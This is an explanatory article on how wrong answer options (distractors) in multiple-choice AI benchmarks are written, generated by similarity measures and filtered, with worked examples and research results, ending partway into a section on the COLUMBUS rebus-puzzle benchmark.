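# Wrong answer options in multiple-choice benchmarks: how they are made and how they are checked

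## What makes a wrong answer option useful?

A multiple-choice benchmark is a test on which an AI model earns points by picking the right answer to each question from a short list. The format comes from school examinations, and so does most of its vocabulary. Test writers call one complete question, with all its options, an *item*. The part that asks the question is the *stem*, the option that the test counts as correct is the *key*, and the options that it counts as wrong are *distractors*. A small item looks like this:

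Which of these animals is a mammal?

- A. Shark
- B. Dolphin
- C. Penguin
- D. Sea turtle

The question is the stem, B is the key, and the other three options are distractors. Each distractor can attract people with a different partial understanding of mammals. Someone who believes that bearing live young makes an animal a mammal might pick the shark, since many sharks do. Someone who judges by warm blood might pick the penguin, and someone who judges by breathing air might pick the turtle. A person who knows that mammals feed their young on milk has no reason to pick any of them.

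Frederick Kelly introduced the multiple-choice format in 1914 with the Kansas Silent Reading Test, a quick measure of schoolchildren's reading, as Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025) recount in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs*. Machine scoring later helped spread it to schools, college admissions and driving tests. AI researchers first borrowed questions from human exams, then wrote their own. According to Balepur and colleagues, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests, and 71% of those in OpenAI's GPT-4 report.

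Benchmarks use multiple choice mainly because scoring takes almost no work and is the same for every model. As Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, an open question usually has many acceptable answers. For example, a grading program might have to accept "dolphin", "the dolphin, because it nurses its calves" and "bottlenose dolphins and their relatives". With multiple choice, the program only has to compare one letter with another.

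That advantage is smaller than it used to be. Chandak and colleagues let a model answer freely and had a second model check the answer against a reference. On problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH, even a small checking model agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based grader (0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For a multiple-choice version of the same problems, agreement with that grader was only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got credit on the multiple-choice version for a problem it had failed in free form. Seeing the options helps, and how much it helps depends on the distractors.

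### The two demands

A distractor has to be wrong but still attract someone who lacks the knowledge or skill that the item tests. *Best Practice MCQ* (2025), Boston University's short guide for people who write medical exam items, requires distractors to be "plausible but clearly incorrect".

Replacing the penguin and the sea turtle with "bicycle" and "thunderstorm" would make the item fail the first demand. It would still have exactly one indisputable right answer, but a test-taker who knows only that mammals are animals would now be choosing between two options. If "brick" replaced the shark as well, the item would no longer test any knowledge of mammals beyond that. Exam writers use options like these more often than one might think, usually because they need a fourth option and have run out of ideas. Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, gives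 an example that asks for the most important factor in growing avocados and offers adequate water, an ideal climate, good luck and a green thumb as options.

The second demand is not met if "seal" replaces "sea turtle". A seal is a tempting choice because, like a dolphin, it is a sleek, air-breathing animal that hunts fish, but it is also a mammal. The item now has two *defensible options*, meaning options that a competent person could justify as correct answers to the stem as written. This makes it an *ambiguous item*. A zoologist can rule out the shark and the penguin but must then guess which mammal the writer intended.

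A similar problem occurred in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the widely used knowledge benchmark MMLU, with extra distractors written by a language model. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) found an item that asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The correct answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors is "does not change". Models score lower on such an item only because they split their choices between two ways of writing the same answer, so the lower score can be mistaken for added difficulty.

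Whether distractors are written by hand or generated by a program, they must be both wrong and tempting, and these demands conflict. An option far from the correct answer is safely wrong but fools nobody, while one close to it is tempting but may also be right.

### What guessing adds to a score

A little arithmetic shows how much the first failure matters. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, with a chance *g* of guessing right. Its expected score is

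score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × *g*

An option is *live* if a guesser cannot rule it out. The chance of guessing correctly, *g*, is 1/4 with four live options and 1/2 with two. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest would therefore score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.70 with four live options and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80 with two. Replacing two live wrong options with implausible ones raises the model's score by ten percentage points even though it knows no more than before.

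| Live options | Score if *k* = 0.6 | Score if *k* = 0.8 | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column matters especially for benchmarks because people mostly use them to compare models. Dead options raise every score, but they raise the weaker model's score more, so a real difference in knowledge looks smaller.

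Solving the formula for *k* gives an estimate of knowledge from a score: *k* = (score − *g*) / (1 − *g*). Lee and Son (2026) do this in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, with *g* set to one over the number of options. This correction counts every option on the page, but the chance of guessing correctly depends on how many are live. In the item set with two dead options, a model that knows 0.60 scores 0.80, and correcting that score as if all four options were live gives an estimate of 0.73.

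Penalties for wrong answers have the same weakness. *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* (Kanzow, 2023) traces one such penalty to 1924. It subtracts 1/(*n* − 1) points for each wrong answer to an item with *n* options, so that blind guessing earns nothing on average. On a four-option item with two dead options, guessing between the other two still earns a third of a point on average. AI benchmarks seldom use penalties. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), which compares scoring schemes across 31 language models, attributes the continued use of plain right-or-wrong scoring to its simplicity. In that comparison, a penalty with the option to abstain left the models in nearly the same order.

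Haladyna considers guessing an overrated threat, because a student would need extraordinary luck to score far above the deserved mark, and recommends three options per item. Luck does even out over a long test, but the average gain from guessing, which the formula describes, stays the same. The recommendation still holds because Haladyna's other reason for it is that fourth and fifth options are typically so implausible that no student would choose them, and adding such an option does not lower *g* at all. Sajjad, Iltaf and Khan (2020) found in *Nonfunctional distractor analysis* that 205 of the 649 distractors in a medical school exam each drew fewer than 5% of the students, the usual threshold for calling a distractor non-functioning.

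The formula is also crude, since it assumes that a test-taker either knows an answer or guesses blindly among equally attractive options. Kanzow points out that most examinees have partial knowledge and that real exams probably violate these assumptions. Lee and Son's experiment shows that they can fail badly. Models had to find the one sentence with a spelling or spacing error in a list of otherwise correct Korean sentences, and the researchers kept the same 30 faulty sentences while lengthening the list from 4 options to 100. If models either recognized an error or guessed blindly, the corrected score would stay the same at every length. With distractors drawn from the full range of difficulty, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.75 to 0.13 for LG's EXAONE 4.0. With easier distractors, EXAONE's fell only from 1.00 to 0.71. So *k* is not a fixed property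 of a model, because it depends on how well the model can tell the key from the particular distractors beside it.

Ambiguous items, by contrast, lower scores. A model that knows everything about mammals has only an even chance on the item with the dolphin and the seal. If a tenth of a benchmark's items have two equally defensible options, a model with perfect knowledge has an expected score of 0.95. In a benchmark with both faults, the dead options can raise the average score about as much as the ambiguous items lower it, so the average can look unremarkable.

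### Correct answers and best answers

Test writers use the word "wrong" in two ways. In a *single correct answer* item, the key is true and every distractor is false. In a *single best answer* item, the distractors may be partly right, as long as the key is clearly better.

Medical exams rely on the second format. The US National Board of Medical Examiners' *NBME Item-Writing Guide* (Billings, DeRuchie and colleagues, 2021) describes a 32-year-old man who had a respiratory infection ten days ago, has grown steadily weaker for the past four days, and has lost his reflexes. Examinees must choose the most likely diagnosis, and the key is Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. The distractors include poliomyelitis and myasthenia gravis, which also cause weakness. Experts would consider each of them somewhat likely but would still agree on the key.

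This works because the phrase "most likely diagnosis" in the stem lets a reader rank all the options from least to most likely. Billings and colleagues contrast it with the stem "Which of the following is true about pseudogout?", followed by options about heredity, pain, sex and treatment. A reader then has to decide whether a partly true statement about women is truer than one about joints. The guide's check for this fault is to cover the options, because someone who knows the subject should usually be able to answer from the stem alone.

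Whether a wrong option could be defended as correct depends on the stem as well as the option. With the options shark, dolphin, penguin and seal, the stem "Which of these animals is a mammal?" is ambiguous because dolphins and seals are both mammals. The same options work with the stem "Which of these animals is most closely related to the sperm whale?" because the dolphin is a toothed whale, while the seal is a more distantly related mammal.

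Best-answer items go wrong when competent people judge the options by different standards. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber discuss a commonsense item that asks how Ash will feel after failing a test and then making up for it on a second attempt. The options are "relieved", "accomplished" and "proud", and the key is "accomplished". It is hard to see what a person would have to know to choose it over the other two. In earlier work that they cite, people rated a distractor as the most plausible option on such commonsense items more than 20% of the time.

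### The rules that educators wrote down

Most advice on writing options goes back to two reviews in educational testing. Thomas Haladyna and Steven Downing based the first, in 1989, on 46 textbooks, and Nova Southeastern University's *Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice* reproduces their list. The second, *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002), checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. The rules are therefore supported partly by agreement among textbook authors, which is weaker than experimental evidence.

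An online copy of the later list, titled *Haladyna (2002)*, includes almost word for word the two requirements that only one option be right and that all distractors be plausible. The other rules for options are more mechanical. Options should be about the same length, have the same grammatical form and kind of content, and not overlap. Writers should avoid words such as "always" and "never", and should not repeat a striking word from the stem in only one option.

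These mechanical rules guard against *shortcuts*, cues in the options that let someone without the tested skill identify the key. Researchers look for shortcuts with an *options-only test*, in which a model tries to find the key without seeing the stem. Some cues also involve the stem. Billings and colleagues give an example whose stem ends "Her diagnosis is most likely to be an:", where "asthma attack" is the only option that begins with a vowel. Length is another common cue, because writers tend to compose the key first and word it more carefully, adding qualifications that the distractors lack. In the mammal item, "dolphin, which breathes air and feeds its calves on milk" would stand out beside "shark".

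A less obvious cue appears when writers make distractors by altering parts of the key. Billings and colleagues give an item on where and in what form local anesthetics work best, with five options that each combine a chemical form (anionic, cationic or uncharged) with a place (inside or outside the nerve membrane). "Inside" appears three times and "outside" twice, while "anionic" appears only once. A test-taker who knows no pharmacology can pick the combination that shares the most with the rest, "cationic" and "inside", and be right. The same cue can appear whenever a person or a program derives distractors from the key.

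AI benchmarks often break the rules for writing good items. *BenchMarker* used language models to judge items from 12 benchmarks against a 19-rule list from nursing education. Benchmarks built from student exams had fewer violations than those written by crowdworkers or programs. Ten models averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others, and leaving out the flawed items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first. However, the judges agreed only moderately with human annotators, and flawed items may be harder for other reasons too, so the eight-point difference does not precisely measure the effect of bad writing. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) points out that removing a flaw changes the item, and that separate evidence is needed to show whether the scores then measure knowledge any better.

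## How do programs find wrong answers that resemble the right one?

Programs that produce distractors need some way to compute "tempting", and most of them use resemblance to the key. A word that looks like the correct answer, or means something similar, will probably attract people who half know the answer. Since the closest words may also be correct, a typical program works in four steps:

1. Collect candidates, such as all the nouns in a dictionary.
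2. Score each candidate by its similarity to the key, the stem or both.
3. Remove candidates that may be correct.
4. Keep the few with the best scores, usually three.

Susanti, Tokunaga and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic distractor generation for multiple-choice English vocabulary questions*, built a similar system for questions like those in the TOEFL English exam, but it filtered candidates before scoring them. *FarsiMCQGen* (2025) applies much the same steps to Persian. It takes the ten words nearest in meaning to the correct answer, adds words that a language model proposes for the gap, filters both groups, ranks the remaining words and keeps three.

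### Where the candidates come from

A program that ranks candidate distractors can only select from its starting pool, so the pool must be wide enough to contain good distractors and narrow enough to exclude most of the bad ones.

Programs often take candidates from a knowledge base, a database that records how concepts relate. WordNet, the best known for English, groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a tree from general to specific. Words that share a parent in the tree are *siblings*, and siblings of the key make good candidates because they belong to the same category but are different things. Ren and Zhu (2020), in *Knowledge-Driven Distractor Generation for Cloze-Style Multiple Choice Questions*, looked for candidates under the parents of the key in WordNet and in Probase, another general knowledge base. Since many words have several meanings, their program also compared the topic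 of the whole sentence with the topic of each parent category. For a sentence about survivors who swim to the bank, it should suggest "bay" rather than a financial term.

Choosing candidates by category made the distractors more plausible. Three proficient English speakers rated the distractors' plausibility on a scale from 0 to 2. The average was 1.30 with candidates from Probase and 1.35 with candidates from WordNet's categories, but 1.06 when the program ranked words from all of WordNet regardless of category.

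Ha and Yaneva (2018), in *Automatic Distractor Suggestion for Multiple-Choice Tests Using Concept Embeddings and Information Retrieval*, compared how many real distractors a program could suggest from narrow and broad pools of candidates. They gave the program the stems and keys of 1,441 items from the US medical licensing exam and drew the candidates from UMLS, a large database of medical terms. A pool of the key's siblings (terms that share a parent with it) held about 29 candidates per item and contained 424 of the exam's distractors. A pool of all terms of the same broad type as the key contained 2,360, but the program then had to rank about 60,000 candidates per item.

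### Closeness in letters

*Lexical similarity* is closeness in the words or letters that two texts share. *Jaccard overlap* divides the number of distinct words that occur in both texts by the number that occur in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

"Kinetic energy" and "potential energy" share one of their three distinct words, so their overlap is 1/3. Texts with the same words score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. For single words, a program can compare letters instead.

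*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. "DNA" becomes "RNA" with one substitution, so the distance is 1. Unlike Jaccard overlap, edit distance depends on letter order, and a smaller number means a closer match.

Both measures are fast, need no dictionary and find look-alikes that a careless reader might confuse. But they ignore meaning, so "dolphin" is two edits from "dauphin", the title of a French crown prince, and five from "porpoise".

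### Closeness in meaning

*Semantic similarity* is closeness in meaning, and a program can estimate it from a tree such as WordNet. Here is a small invented one:

- substance
  - nutrient
    - carbohydrate, saccharide
      - sugar
        - glucose
    - fat
  - fuel
    - hydrocarbon
  - salt
    - carbonate

The simplest measure counts the links between two words in the tree. "Carbohydrate" and "fat" are two links apart, one up to "nutrient" and one down to "fat". "Carbohydrate" and "glucose" are also two links apart, both going down from "carbohydrate". "Carbohydrate" and "saccharide" are synonyms and share a place in the tree, so their distance is zero.

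The *Wu-Palmer score* also takes into account how specific the words are. It finds the lowest point in the tree that covers both words and compares its depth with theirs, counting the top of the tree as depth 1:

score = 2 × depth of the shared point / (depth of word 1 + depth of word 2)

"Carbohydrate" and "fat" are both at depth 3, and their closest shared ancestor, "nutrient", is at depth 2, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. "Glucose" is at depth 5, and its closest shared ancestor with "carbohydrate" is "carbohydrate" itself, at depth 3, so that pair scores 6/8, or 0.75.

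Trees only cover what their editors put in them. An *embedding* avoids this by representing each word or text as a list of numbers that a program learns from a large body of writing, so that texts used in similar ways lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is the *cosine* of the angle between two lists:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two lists' lengths. Suppose that "carbohydrate" is (4, 3), "glucose" is (3, 4) and "hydrocarbon" is (0, 5). All three have length 5. The cosine of "carbohydrate" and "glucose" is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and that of "carbohydrate" and "hydrocarbon" is (0 + 15) / 25 = 0.60. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. Those that Ha and Yaneva used for medical terms have 200 each.

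Human writers seem to choose distractors close to the key. In the medical exam, Ha and Yaneva found an average cosine of 0.41 between a distractor and its key, compared with 0.03 between random pairs of terms. But a high cosine does not mean that two terms have the same meaning. *Generating Adequate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that antonyms also tend to have high cosines, because they often occur in the same contexts.

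### One key, several rankings

The choice of measure can change the distractors completely. In one of Ren and Zhu's items, test-takers complete the sentence "The main source of energy for your body is ___", and the key is "carbohydrate". The table lists five candidates' scores against that key, using the letters of each word and the small tree above.

| Candidate | Letter overlap (Jaccard) | Edit distance | Wu-Palmer score | Also correct? |
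|---|---|---|---|---|
| hydrocarbon | 0.73 | 10 | 0.33 | no |
| carbonate | 0.64 | 4 | 0.33 | no |
| saccharide | 0.50 | 8 | 1.00 | yes |
| glucose | 0.21 | 10 | 0.75 | yes |
| fat | 0.18 | 10 | 0.67 | no |

"Hydrocarbon" shares the most letters with the key, but edit distance favors "carbonate" because the shared letters in "hydrocarbon" are in a different order. The tree ranks "saccharide" and "glucose" highest, but both are correct answers. The original item used "fat" as a distractor, which is an excellent choice because fat is also a source of energy, though not the main one. Yet "fat" ranks last or joint last in spelling similarity and only third in similarity of meaning, behind the two correct answers.

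Real rankers gave similar results when Ren and Zhu ran them on this key. Edit distance returned "aldehydes", "carboxylic acid" and "alcohol". A method based on word embeddings returned "starch", "glycerol" and "glucose", even though it included a filter meant to remove distractors that are also correct. Ren and Zhu count "glucose" as a correct answer, and starch is also a carbohydrate.

A synonym of the key scores high on similarity because it means the same thing, so it is also a correct answer. It can replace the key in the stem without changing whether the sentence is true. More specific words, such as "glucose", are often correct too. A score that compares only the candidate and the key leaves out the stem, so it cannot distinguish a similar wrong answer from a second right answer.

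Susanti and colleagues describe a question from a real test that asked for the word closest in meaning to "concept". The key was "idea", and an embedding-based program had added "notion" as a distractor. Of the 19 students who saw this version, eight chose "notion" and two chose "idea".

### Keeping correct answers out

The most direct way to avoid a second correct answer is to check candidates against a synonym list. Susanti and colleagues removed every candidate that WordNet or Merriam-Webster lists as a synonym of the key. This removes "notion" but would miss "glucose", which is a kind of carbohydrate, not a synonym for it. A program can also exclude everything above and below the key in a tree, if the tree is complete.

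Another safeguard is an upper limit on similarity. Zhang and colleagues kept only words whose cosine similarity to the key was between about 0.6 and 0.85, assuming that closer words might be correct and more distant ones would not tempt anyone. They also removed candidates that contain the key, such as "breaking news" for "news", and probable misspellings, such as "knowladge". They then ranked the remaining words by a combination of cosine similarity, Wu-Palmer score and edit distance.

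Human judges found that 84% of the 101 resulting items had three adequate distractors. They judged grammar, relevance and power to distract, but their criteria included no separate check that each distractor was wrong. In one item that the paper prints as a success, the question is what might duplicate itself. The key is "the deoxyribonucleic acid molecule" and one distractor is "the deoxyribonucleic acid polymer". DNA is a polymer, so the distractor is as good an answer as the key. No fixed limit on similarity can prevent this, because some excellent distractors are closer to the key than some other correct answers are.

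#### Checking the fit in the sentence

A program can also look for signs that a candidate is correct by putting it into the stem and seeing whether the result looks like something people write. Susanti and colleagues adapted the embedding-based program that suggested "notion" from a 2017 method by Jiang and Lee for Chinese fill-in-the-blank questions. Their program joins each candidate to the word on either side of the gap and removes the candidate if the three-word sequence suggests an acceptable answer. Ren and Zhu searched the web for the full completed sentence, extracted simple statements from the results and compared them with the statement the candidate would produce. A close match suggested that the candidate was correct.

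Fit is an awkward signal, because it also makes a distractor tempting. Susanti and colleagues in fact rewarded it. Their score for a candidate *c* adds and subtracts three ranks, and the lowest total wins:

score(*c*) = rank by similarity to the tested word + rank by fit in the passage − rank by similarity to the key

A candidate that is second closest to the tested word, third best in the passage and fortieth closest to the key scores 2 + 3 − 40 = −35. A candidate that ranks first on all three measures is probably a synonym. It scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is much worse because lower scores are better.

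In a gap-filling question, a word that fits the passage well may be correct, which makes it a risky distractor. A synonym question also requires the answer to match the meaning of the original word, so a word can fit the passage and still be wrong. For example, if a passage describes dinosaurs too crippled to "cope" and the key is "adapt", "move" is a fair distractor because it fits well but does not mean the same as "cope".

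#### Checking whether one option implies another

*Natural language inference* is the task of judging whether one text implies (*entails*) another, contradicts it or does neither. Models trained for this task can compare whole sentences, so they can catch paraphrases that no synonym list contains.

In *DisGeM*, Çavuşoğlu, Şen and Sert (2024) used such a model in two rounds. In the first, they replaced the key in the source text with a candidate and asked the model to compare the two versions. If each version entailed the other, they dropped the candidate. In the second, they compared the surviving candidates with one another in the same way and dropped the lower-scoring candidate from any pair that matched.

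The second round deals with a different fault, distractors that mean the same thing as each other. A test-taker can rule out both, since only one option can be right. In one item from Susanti and colleagues, the tested word was "miniature" and the distractors included "life-sized" and "lifelike". None of the 23 students who saw the item chose either. They may have avoided these words for other reasons, but the expert who reviewed the items also objected to such pairs.

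The filter is lenient because it removes a candidate only if entailment holds in both directions. If the right answer is "carbohydrate", it would keep "glucose", because "the main source of energy for your body is glucose" entails that the main source is a carbohydrate, but not the reverse. It would also keep "nutrient", which must be correct if "carbohydrate" is. A stricter filter that removes a candidate if entailment holds in either direction would remove both words, but also some good distractors. For a picture of a woman holding a black dog, where the right answer is "she is holding a dog", the stricter filter would remove "she is holding a brown dog", which is plainly wrong but entails the right answer.

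Neither version can detect that two options are both correct if neither entails the other. For example, if a picture shows people at a restaurant table with a cake and the question asks why they are there, "they are hungry" and "it is her birthday" may both be true. To notice this problem, a program has to consider the question and its context. In *Distractor Generation Using Generative and Discriminative Capabilities of Transformer-based Models*, Taslimipoor, Benedetto and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that reads the passage, the question and one option, and predicts whether the option is correct. They then grouped the remaining distractors by meaning and kept one from each group.

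### How well the results held up

Susanti and colleagues ran the most realistic of these tests. They made three versions of each of 45 TOEFL questions, using the original distractors, distractors from their own program, or distractors from their adaptation of Jiang and Lee's method. Eighty Japanese university students, in three groups, answered a mixture of the versions, so that nobody saw the same question twice. A professional item writer also judged all the distractors.

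| | Adapted Jiang and Lee method | Susanti and colleagues' program | Original TOEFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's average rating (1 to 5) | 2.87 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Distractors too similar to the key or tested word (of 135) | 26 | 3 | 1 |
| Distractors that stronger students chose more often than weaker ones | 40 | 26 | 24 |

The drop from 26 to 3 suggests that the synonym lists and the penalty for similarity to the key worked. But the comparison somewhat favors the new program, because Jiang and Lee designed their method for questions that ask for the missing word itself, and Susanti and colleagues left out one of its two filters after it removed nothing in their small trial. The comparison also relied on only one expert.

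The last row is harder to interpret. A distractor that attracts the strongest students looks like a second correct answer, yet even the professional TOEFL distractors included 24 of these. The researchers found that 23 of the 24 fitted well into the passage without being synonyms, as "move" does. Only the adapted method had any synonyms, which made up 11 of its 40 distractors of this kind.

Ren and Zhu tested their program on 2,880 fill-in-the-blank items about science, vocabulary, common sense and trivia. They trained a ranker to place distractors written by people above other candidates, using 33 features of each candidate, including edit distance, Jaccard overlap, embedding similarity and the web-search score. Three judges then rated distractors for 50 items. Ren and Zhu call a distractor *reliable* if it is actually wrong.

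| Ranking method, with candidates from Probase | Reliable | Average plausibility (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 94.3% | 1.23 |
| Word embeddings with a filter | 97.0% | 1.19 |
| Embeddings from the language model BERT | 95.0% | 1.27 |
| No further ranking | 99.2% | 1.26 |
| Ren and Zhu's trained ranker | 99.3% | 1.30 |
| Distractors written by people | 100% | 1.41 |

If each item has three distractors, 95% of distractors are actually wrong, and errors occur independently, only 0.95³, or 86%, of items would have no correct distractors. At 99.3%, the figure is 98%.

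The most surprising result is in the row without further ranking. Taking the most typical members of the key's own category did almost as well as the trained ranker, and better on reliability than all three similarity measures. With only 50 items, the gap between 1.26 and 1.30 is too small to mean much. The ranker looked better in a separate trial, in which people answered 50 items without knowing the keys and could choose among distractors from several programs. They chose the ranker's distractors 14% of the time, compared with 3% for edit distance and 4% for word embeddings. The BERT-based method reached 12%, but people may have chosen some of its distractors because they were correct.

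Ha and Yaneva judged their program by how often its suggestions matched the distractors that exam writers had written. The program ranked candidates by their cosine similarity to the stem and key combined, then moved up those that appeared in medical abstracts a search engine returned for the stem. Its top 20 suggestions included 572 of the 2,831 distractors it could have found, or about one in five, and the search step accounted for 80 of them.

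One of their examples shows why the search step helped. The question describes a man with a peptic ulcer and sudden gout, and the correct answer is the drug colchicine. Ranking by cosine alone produced mostly chemical relatives of colchicine that few doctors would consider. After the search step, the list included three drugs that patients with gout take: probenecid, sulfinpyrazone and indomethacin. Indomethacin would make a very good distractor because it treats acute gout but is dangerous for someone with an ulcer.

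The same list had both faults that the filters are meant to prevent. It included Benemid, a brand name for probenecid. It also included an older name for prednisolone, a steroid that doctors also give for acute gout and that some might defend as an answer here. Ha and Yaneva acknowledge that a suggestion may also be correct, and they leave the final choice to a human writer.

Agreement with human writers is an imperfect measure because a program gets full credit for any distractor the writer used, even a bad one, but none for a good one the writer did not think of.

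### Adversarial matching

All these programs choose distractors for one item at a time. In *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018), Rowan Zellers and colleagues instead reused correct answers across a whole benchmark, Visual Commonsense Reasoning (VCR), which has 290,000 questions about still images from films. Crowdworkers wrote only the questions and correct answers. A procedure called *adversarial matching* then used each correct answer as a distractor for three other questions.

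Recycling answers also makes their wording a poor clue to which option is correct, because each answer appears once as the key and three times as a distractor. A model that saw only the four options picked the key 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from chance.

The difficulty is to decide which answer goes with which question. A good distractor has to be relevant to the new question but must not mean the same as its key. For question *i*, with key *rᵢ*, the procedure scores each answer *rⱼ* from elsewhere in the dataset as follows:

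score = log P_rel(*qᵢ*, *rⱼ*) + λ × log(1 − P_sim(*rᵢ*, *rⱼ*))

P_rel is the probability that the answer belongs with the question, according to a model trained to tell real question-and-answer pairs from random ones. P_sim is the probability that the answer and the key mean the same thing. An inference model estimates it using the strict rule, which counts entailment in either direction. Both logarithms are zero or negative, and the best possible score is zero.

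The program assigns each answer to exactly one question, looking for the assignment with the highest total score. If it gave each question its highest-scoring answer instead, a few general answers would turn up everywhere. It repeats this assignment step three times, and in later rounds the penalty also covers similarity to the distractors a question already has.

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily similarity to the key counts against a candidate. The table gives the scores of three invented candidates for one question, using natural logarithms.

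| Candidate | P_rel | P_sim | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the key | 0.90 | 0.99 | **−0.15** | −0.57 | −460.62 |
| Relevant but different answer | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.51 | **−0.52** | −11.05 |
| Answer about something else | 0.05 | 0.01 | −3.00 | −3.00 | **−4.00** |

When λ is very small, the program picks the paraphrase, which gives the item two correct answers. When λ is very large, it picks the irrelevant answer, which makes the item too easy. At values in between, it picks the candidate that a human writer would want.

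Zellers and colleagues set λ by having crowdworkers answer 100 items at each of several values, then choosing values at which people still got about 90% right. These were 0.1 for the answers and 0.01 for a second task, in which the options are reasons for an answer. A value as low as 0.01 would let any near-paraphrases through, but 0.01 probably worked because almost every reason in the dataset was unique.

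Answers refer to people by number, so the program had to renumber them to match the new image, which sometimes produced nonsense such as a person kissing themselves. The program also matched answers only within groups that used the same pronouns. Otherwise, a question about a man might have had three wrong options about "her", and a model could have found the right answer by gender alone.

Recycled answers also remained somewhat easy to spot. A version of BERT that read the question and options without the image got 54% right. Zellers and colleagues suspect that the penalty on similarity is partly responsible, at least when the options are reasons for an answer, because when four options differ greatly, one often suits the question best even without the image.

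### Which methods are still in use

In their survey *Distractor Generation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, Alhazmi, Sheng and colleagues (2024) already classed word-list and knowledge-base methods as traditional and described a shift towards language models, which can write distractors directly. The scores reported above for programs from 2018 to 2020 are therefore out of date, but the steps those programs used are still current. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 use similarity to shortlist wrong answers before a language model or a person makes the final choice.

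*TutorCaseBench* (2026) is a good example. It tests whether AI tutors can choose a suitable response to a student who is, say, refusing to work. The distractors are responses that helped other students in published case studies. An embedding-based formula looks for responses from a similar classroom situation that addressed a different problem in a different way:

score = similarity of setting × (1 − similarity of behavior) × (1 − similarity to the valid responses)

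When the setting is similar (0.8) and the behavior is fairly different (0.3), a response unlike the valid ones (0.2) scores 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.45, while a paraphrase of a valid response (0.9) scores only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.06. Like adversarial matching, the formula rewards relevance and penalizes similarity to the key. Embeddings cannot reliably recognize a paraphrase of a valid response, so a language model made the final choice, picking three of the ten highest-scoring candidates.

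Upper and lower limits on similarity are also still in use. *RRS-10K* (2026), a benchmark of satellite and aerial images, ranks possible options by their similarity to the image, then discards the least similar as too easy and the most similar as too easily confused with the key. Human experts then check the items. The picture-puzzle benchmark COLUMBUS also uses similarity to choose its distractors.

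Inference filters are also still in use. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Keep It in Mind*, used one for questions about videos from body-worn cameras, such as where an object is relative to the wearer. After a language model had refined the options, an inference model compared every pair, and the program replaced any that overlapped. In their instructions for repairing such options, they warn against merely adding or removing a detail of position. For example, "the cup is on the table" and "the cup is on the table to your left" can both be true, but "the cup is on the shelf" contradicts both.

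Reusing correct answers from other questions remains popular because it takes little effort. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of questions about invented events, pools the answers to all its questions and has a language model rank them as options for each one. *PerCoR* (2025) does something similar for unfinished Persian sentences, using embeddings in place of the two models used for VCR. It tunes the weights in its formula to select the most challenging distractors. Selecting for difficulty alone is risky, though, because an item with two correct answers is also difficult. Zellers and colleagues avoided this by requiring that people could still answer the questions.

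## Why can similarity make one puzzle too easy and another ambiguous?

COLUMBUS is an automatically generated benchmark of 1,005 *rebus puzzles*, pictures that encode a word or phrase through the look and position of text or icons. For example, the word BROTHER in oversized letters stands for "big brother". Each item shows one picture and asks which of four phrases it represents. Kraaijveld, Jiang and colleagues (2024) chose the multiple-choice format to make scoring simple and keep ambiguity low. They wanted to test lateral thinking, or solving a problem by looking at it in an unusual way. Some of them had already done this with text riddles in another benchmark, BRAINTEASER.

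A program draws the pictures, and a similarity formula selects the distractors. The formula compares each candidate phrase with the words in the picture but doesn't account for their arrangement, which can make a puzzle too easy or ambiguous. If no distractor has the same words as the key, a test-taker can find the key just by matching words. If a distractor is only another wording of the key, it may fit the picture equally well.

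### From a phrase to a picture

Kraaijveld and colleagues began with 9,745 common phrases from Wiktionary and an idiom website, and 8,957 compound words from a research database. Their program uses 18 rules of three kinds to turn these into pictures. Keywords in the phrase trigger most of the rules.

| Kind of rule | What it controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How one element looks | "Blue" in "blueprints" turns the word PRINT blue |
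| Relational | Where two elements stand | "In" puts one element inside another |
| Modifier | Repetition, sound-alikes and icons | "Account for" becomes ACCOUNT four times, because "for" sounds like "four" |

For the phrase "pull the wool over eyes", the program takes these steps:

1. Drop "the", which is on a short list of words to ignore.
2. Find the keyword "over", which puts one element above another, and split the phrase there into "pull wool" and "eyes".
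3. Replace "eyes" with IIII, because several letter I's sound like "eyes".
4. Place PULL and WOOL side by side, with IIII underneath.

After discarding layouts that would be too crowded, the program had 4,386 puzzles left. Kraaijveld and colleagues kept the 1,000 with the most rules and position relations, expecting these to be the hardest, and removed unreadable pictures by hand. For each puzzle with icons, they also made a text-only copy. The final set has 634 puzzles with text only and 371 with at least one icon.

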